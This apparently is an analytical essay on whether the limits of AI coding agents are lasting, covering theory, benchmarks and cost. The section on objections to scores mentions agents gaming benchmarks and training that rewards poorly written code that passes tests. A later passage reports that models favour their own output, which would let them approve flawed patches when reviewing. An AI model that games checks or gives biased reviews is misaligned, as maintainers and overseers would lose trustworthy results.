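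*Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) has the fullest list of obstacles. It describes nine, including long inputs and a weak understanding of whole codebases. The researchers do not call any of these permanent, and they think AI could take over most routine development while people decide what to build and how to balance competing goals. People who argue that the limits are lasting mostly make stronger claims about obstacles that these researchers hope to remove.

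Whether a limit is fundamental also depends on what it applies to. A bare model writes its answer without running anything, while a model with tools can run the program, time it and search the project. A few limits apply to any reasoner, including people.

### Learning from ordinary code

A language model learns to produce text like its training data, and most people who publish code needed it to work, not to run as fast as possible. A model that imitates them well should write code of ordinary speed. Huang and colleagues suspected this when they published EffiBench in 2024. Gu and colleagues add that later training can reinforce this tendency, because any correct program earns the reward for passing tests, even if it is badly written. Highly optimised code is also rare in the training data, since few people can write it.

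If this is right, a model's first attempt should be about as fast as ordinary human code, and it should trail expert code most where the expert used an uncommon technique. Both predictions held for older models. On ENAMEL, GPT-4 scored about the same as ordinary human solutions. The agents tested on FORMULACODE fell furthest behind where the expert had moved work to lower-level code.

Imitation determines how likely a model is to write a given program, but it doesn't limit which programs the model can write. Suppose one in 20 of a model's programs uses the fast algorithm. Someone who asks once will get a slow program 95% of the time, but an agent that writes 20 programs and times them all has a 64% chance of finding at least one fast one (1 − 0.95²⁰). Training can also change the odds, as Chambon and colleagues showed by rewarding measured speed. According to GSO's winter update, newer models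 reason more about algorithmic complexity before editing.

Automated search can produce code that runs faster than what people have written. Gu and colleagues describe AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system that used reinforcement learning and in 2023 found what were then the best known routines for sorting three to five items. A programmer soon wrote a shorter and faster one by hand. In 2025, two researchers beat both with a search method that used no machine learning and ran about 100 times faster than AlphaDev. Gu and colleagues use the example to show that people could still find better algorithms.

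Ordinary training data therefore mainly limits a bare model's first attempt. It still affects an agent if the model never proposes the fast version, or if the inputs are too small to show the speedup.

### Tracing a program without running it

Gu and colleagues point out that training often treats programs as plain text, with no information about what happens when they run. They cite an earlier experiment in which extra training on descriptions paired with code made models better at writing code but not at working out what it does. A pessimist would conclude that models can't reliably predict what unfamiliar code will do, and so can't determine whether a change is safe or fast.

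Theory gives this view some support. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process a prompt in a fixed number of layers. Each layer does many calculations at once, but the layers run one after another, so a single pass has the same number of consecutive steps regardless of the prompt's length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that if a transformer's numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length, one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with gates that can count how many of their inputs are on.

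TC⁰ includes adding, multiplying and sorting numbers, but probably not predicting what this program prints:

```python
cups = [0, 1, 2, 3, 4]
for i, j in swaps:
    cups[i], cups[j] = cups[j], cups[i]
print(cups)
```

The program swaps five numbered cups, two at a time, and prints their final order. If TC⁰ is smaller than the related class NC¹, as complexity theorists generally believe, no transformer of this kind can predict the final order in one pass for lists of swaps of every length. The theorem does not give the length at which a particular model starts to fail, and the model might never be given a list that long in practice.

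A model can get around the limit by writing down the order after every swap, because each new token comes from another pass. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) that transformers with enough of these written steps can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Polynomial time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. In practice, this uses many tokens, and errors build up. A model that gets each swap right 99.99% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing 10,000 swaps without a mistake.

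An agent can run the program in a few milliseconds and avoid such mistakes, so the theorem about one pass has little bearing on what agents can do. The theorem may help explain why models without tools rely on familiar names when they predict a program's output, though they still predicted most outputs correctly without those names.

An agent still has to decide what to run. Gu and colleagues divide this into choosing a tool, deciding when to use it, using it on the right part of the program and acting on the output. Agents make mistakes here. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged a lock by reading the code instead of simulating traffic, and GPT-5.1 did better when the harness ran the profiler for it.

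These failures look more like habits than permanent limits, since changing the harness can reduce them. According to Siegel, the same models explore, search and run code 1.5 to 2 times as much in their own company's harness as in a generic one, and score noticeably higher.

### Properties that no method can always check

Running a program gives its output for only one input, but optimised code must match the original on every valid input. No method can always decide whether it does.

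To see why, suppose somebody had a checker that could always tell whether two functions give the same results. They could take any program P and write these functions:

```python
def f(n):
    return 0

def g(n):
    # Run P for n steps, then see whether it has finished
    return 1 if finished_within(P, n) else 0
```

If P never finishes, g always returns 0 and the two functions match. If P finishes after 500 steps, they differ from n = 500 onwards. The checker could therefore tell whether any given program will finish. Alan Turing's work of 1936 rules this out, because a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of the checker's answer. In 1953, Henry Rice extended the result to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or all lack.

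The proof applies to any fixed procedure, whether a person, a language model or a conventional tool carries it out. People have no special way around it in practice either. For example, a few lines of code can go through the even numbers above 2 and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach raised the underlying question in 1742, and mathematicians worked on it for more than 280 years without finding out whether the program would ever stop. Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle go through every possible state, but one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 billion states, far too many to check.

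People can still prove that a particular program is correct. Gu and colleagues give the example of FSCQ, a file system whose developers proved that it recovers without losing data after any sequence of crashes. The developers first had to invent a new logic for describing crashes, a step Gu and colleagues thought would be very difficult for AI. The general result explains why tests check only a sample of a program's possible behavior, whoever writes them. Human experts work under the same restriction, so the result can't explain why an agent does worse than an expert.

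The table compares four questions that come up when someone changes a program.

| Question | Bare model | Model with tools | Any reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the program output for this input? | Often has to guess if the calculation is long | Can run it | Can run it |
| How fast is it on this machine? | Can only estimate | Can measure it | Can measure it |
| Do the old and new versions agree on every input? | No general method | No general method | No general method |
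| Which undocumented behaviour do users rely on? | Can only guess | Can look for clues in the project | Has to ask or observe the users |

### Keeping a whole codebase in view

Gu and colleagues argue that good programming requires something like a mental model of the entire codebase, which language models struggle to form. Their example is speeding up a database query, which requires finding all the code that handles it, understanding the algorithm and its details, and fitting a faster version into the rest of the system. A longer context window may not give models this understanding, because a model can have all the code in its input and still not use the right parts.

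Part of the difficulty comes from attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. The model gives each token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If one relevant token has a score of a and the other n − 1 tokens have a score of 0, the relevant token's weight is

eᵃ / (eᵃ + n − 1)

With a = 10, the weight is about 96% among 1,000 tokens, 18% among 100,000 and 2% among a million. The relevant line has not changed, but the other tokens take up more of the total weight. With a = 15, the weight among a million tokens is still about 77%, so a model that learns to separate relevant from irrelevant code more sharply can cope with a longer input. The arithmetic therefore shows why long inputs are hard, but it does not show that they are impossible to handle. Real models also have many layers and compute many sets of weights in each.

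Searching for the relevant code can also fail. In one case that Gu and colleagues describe, a keyword search based on a bug report for the charting library Chart.js found the files for scales and drawing, but the fix belonged in the files for bars. In another, a model from 2023 or earlier had to complete a test named test_case_convert_camel_to_snake. It called convert_camel_to_snake, although the rest of the project used camel_to_snake.

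If attention is the cause, agents should get worse as the codebase grows and should miss code far from their edits. There is evidence for both. The models in LongCodeU did worse on long inputs, and agents on SWE-Bench ProMax often updated the central files but not the others. But human maintainers don't remember a million lines either. They search for every call to a function, or rename it and see where the compiler reports errors. An agent can do the same, and the model that invented convert_camel_to_snake would have got an error as soon as it ran the test.

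The rise in Codebase QnA scores during 2026 is also evidence against a fixed limit, since those questions require agents to connect code from several files. Behaviour that no search or compiler can trace, such as two services depending on the order in which messages arrive, remains hard for both agents and people.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Some of the information a programmer needs is not in the codebase. One project may accept slower code to keep it simple, while another may accept unreadable code to save a millisecond. Gu and colleagues observe that requests rarely mention such trade-offs and that models often guess a project's unwritten rules incorrectly. In one of their examples, which resembles the earlier Astropy failure, models asked to support reading a new file format did not add support for writing it, which developers normally include by convention.

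The public code in training data shows the finished program, but usually not the failed attempts or the reasons for choosing one design over another. Companies can record some of this. Gu and colleagues cite Google's logs of individual edits, failed builds and reviewers' comments, and note that collecting such data raises privacy and ownership questions.

If this argument is right, a stronger model will not help much when a fact is missing, but supplying the fact will. In one small example, adding one warning was enough for Gemini 3 Pro to pass the Django task about the maximum length of a text field. The developers in METR's first trial also said the AI made mistakes because it lacked knowledge about their projects that they had never written down.

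A skilled programmer who joins a project also lacks the knowledge that isn't in the code, but they ask for it. Models rarely asked when Gu and colleagues wrote. Most benchmarks give the agent nobody to ask, so they cannot measure whether newer agents have improved at asking. Any person or model that has only the code faces this limit, and it goes away when someone supplies the missing information.

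### A year of rising scores

One reason to think the limits are temporary is that scores have risen quickly. GSO's top score went from under 5% to over 40% in about a year. On SWE Atlas, Siegel reports that the Claude Opus 4 series rose from under 20% to about 45% on refactoring in about eight months and more than doubled its score for writing tests. In experiments, profilers, repeated attempts and training on measured speed have each raised scores further. A permanent limit should eventually make scores level off, but they had not done so on these benchmarks by mid-2026. Siegel saw a ceiling just below 50% in May, but the best agents have since passed it on the question tests.

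ByteDance Seed (2026), in *EdgeBench*, tried to measure the pace directly. ByteDance Seed is the AI research group of TikTok's parent company. Its benchmark has 134 tasks from software, science, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. Human experts would need an estimated 57 hours for each on average, and agents get at least 12. An agent can test its work as it likes and submit versions to a hidden judge, which returns scores or other feedback. Averaged over all the tasks, an agent's best score so far closely follows this curve:

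S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time spent, S_max is the score at which the curve levels off, t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half of S_max, and β controls how steeply the curve rises. With S_max = 60, t_mid = 1 hour and β = 1, the score is 40 after two hours, 48 after four and about 55 after twelve. Claude Opus 4.8's measured averages at those times were 39.0, 45.7 and 51.3. More time helps a given model less and less, so most further progress has to come from better models, tools or feedback.

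To compare models from different dates, the researchers picked 18 tasks on which first attempts scored about the same, just under 7 points on average, and measured how many points each model gained in two hours. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, gained about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, which came out 221 days earlier. That is one doubling every 74 days, though a trend line through the leading models gives a doubling time of about three months. A larger share of the newer models' submissions improved on their previous best score, so their advantage did not come only from submitting more often.

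The estimate covers only 18 tasks from several fields, so it may not describe software in particular. The trend also can't continue for long in this form. A model that starts at 7 points and gains 50 can't double its gain, because that would take it to 107 on a scale that ends at 100.

In *EdgeBench*, one continuous 12-hour run by Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 on 17 tasks, while the best of six separate two-hour runs averaged 36.1. Shetty and colleagues had found the reverse with older models on GSO. The tasks and time limits differ, but newer agents may be better at building on their own earlier work. On 42 *EdgeBench* tasks, Opus 4.8 scored higher with a context window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 points after twelve. At least in that range, the benefit of more context outweighed any harm from distraction.

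All of these gains depended on a judge. On a task about reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal, a GPT-5.5 agent made 224 submissions, and only 27 improved its best score by at least 0.1 points. Its score rose from 42.8 to 67.0, partly because the judge graded each part separately, so the agent had feedback on which was weakest. Few software projects have a way to grade 224 versions of a patch so precisely.

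### Objections to the argument from scores

Agents tend to solve the easy tasks in a benchmark first, so an early rise in scores may be weak evidence of progress on the hard ones. On SWE-bench Verified, however, Claude Opus 5 solved nearly all the one-to-four-hour tasks, most of which Claude Opus 4.5 had failed less than a year earlier. Strict scores on SlopCodeBench have risen much more slowly, so agents can evidently become much better at single repairs without becoming much better at extending their own code flawlessly.

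The expert patches in GSO and SWE-bench are public, so newer models may have seen more of the answers in training. The slower progress on SlopCodeBench, whose problems were new, is consistent with this. Memorization is a less likely explanation for the *EdgeBench* trend, because a model that remembered a solution would normally have started with a higher score, and the models' first attempts were about equally good.

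**Benchmark gaming.** GSO's November 2025 check found too little successful gaming to explain a rise of about 40 points, unless it has since become much more common. But the risk may increase as agents get more feedback, since the largest correction in *PerfAgent* was for an agent that could time its code repeatedly.

The objection that tests reward only what they can check is harder to answer, because a higher score on the same kind of test can't refute it. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, argue that benchmarks often leave out work that is hard to grade, and that AI companies sometimes train models for the benchmark. They add that designers often base a benchmark's difficulty on what earlier models could do instead of on what a human worker does. Gu and colleagues make a similar argument about training, where a test suite gives full reward to code that nobody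 would want to maintain. If they are right, scores for speed and test results should rise faster than maintainers' approval. METR found such a gap on SWE-bench Verified, but only with models from 2025 or earlier.

### Specification, verification and cost

A third view is that models will keep improving at writing code, and the remaining limits will be in specifying what the code should do, checking that it does it, and paying for both. Gu and colleagues come close to this view. They doubt that people will always want an agent to optimise code on its own, because the best choice can depend on the hardware and the fastest version may be hard to read.

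Specifications are often incomplete even when experts write the code. When Chen and colleagues re-ran GSO's expert patches, one failed on some machines because it relied on particular processor instructions. The benchmark's tasks don't name a processor, so an agent that copied the expert's idea could have failed the same way. Writing complete specifications takes a lot of work. The maintainers who wrote FrontierCode's tasks had to put into words and tests what they would otherwise judge during a review.

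If this view is right, the human share of writing code should fall much faster than the human share of steering it. Google DeepMind's experience is consistent with this. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and noted that people remain involved even where AI has automated parts of the work. Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

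The 88% figure describes how one company worked in 2026, so it is weak evidence about what agents will be able to do. It does not measure how often the AI would have failed alone, because "steer" could mean rescuing a broken design or typing one sentence of instructions, and a company may require human involvement as a matter of policy.

Tests by the research group Epoch AI come closer to measuring ability on work without a ready-made grading script. Its staff gave models tasks from their own jobs, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard they apply to colleagues. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher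 than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The usual benchmarks apparently don't measure something that matters for this work.

Most of these tasks do not involve programming, so they provide no direct evidence about slow code, but some of the failures resemble those of coding agents. Hong found that models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. That preference is a serious problem for verification, because the obvious way to save human reviewers' time is to have models check each other's code. A model that favours model-written work will approve patches it should send back.

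Specification and verification may also be temporary limits. Agents can ask questions, write tests and construct formal proofs, and they are improving at some of this. On the 13 formal-mathematics tasks in *EdgeBench*, which require machine-checked proofs, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 55.0 points after 12 hours, compared with 14.1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If the specification leaves out the order of a customer list, a program proved to meet it can still send the discount to the wrong person.

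Cost limits how much checking anyone will do. If an agent produces an optimisation for $4 and a developer earning $100 an hour spends two hours checking it, the total is $204. A free model would cut that by only 2%, whereas better tests that shortened the review to 15 minutes would reduce the total to $29. The speedup must also be worth the cost. A patch that saves a second on a job that runs once a day will never save enough money to cover a two-hour review, but the same saving in a program that runs a million times a day could cover it within hours.
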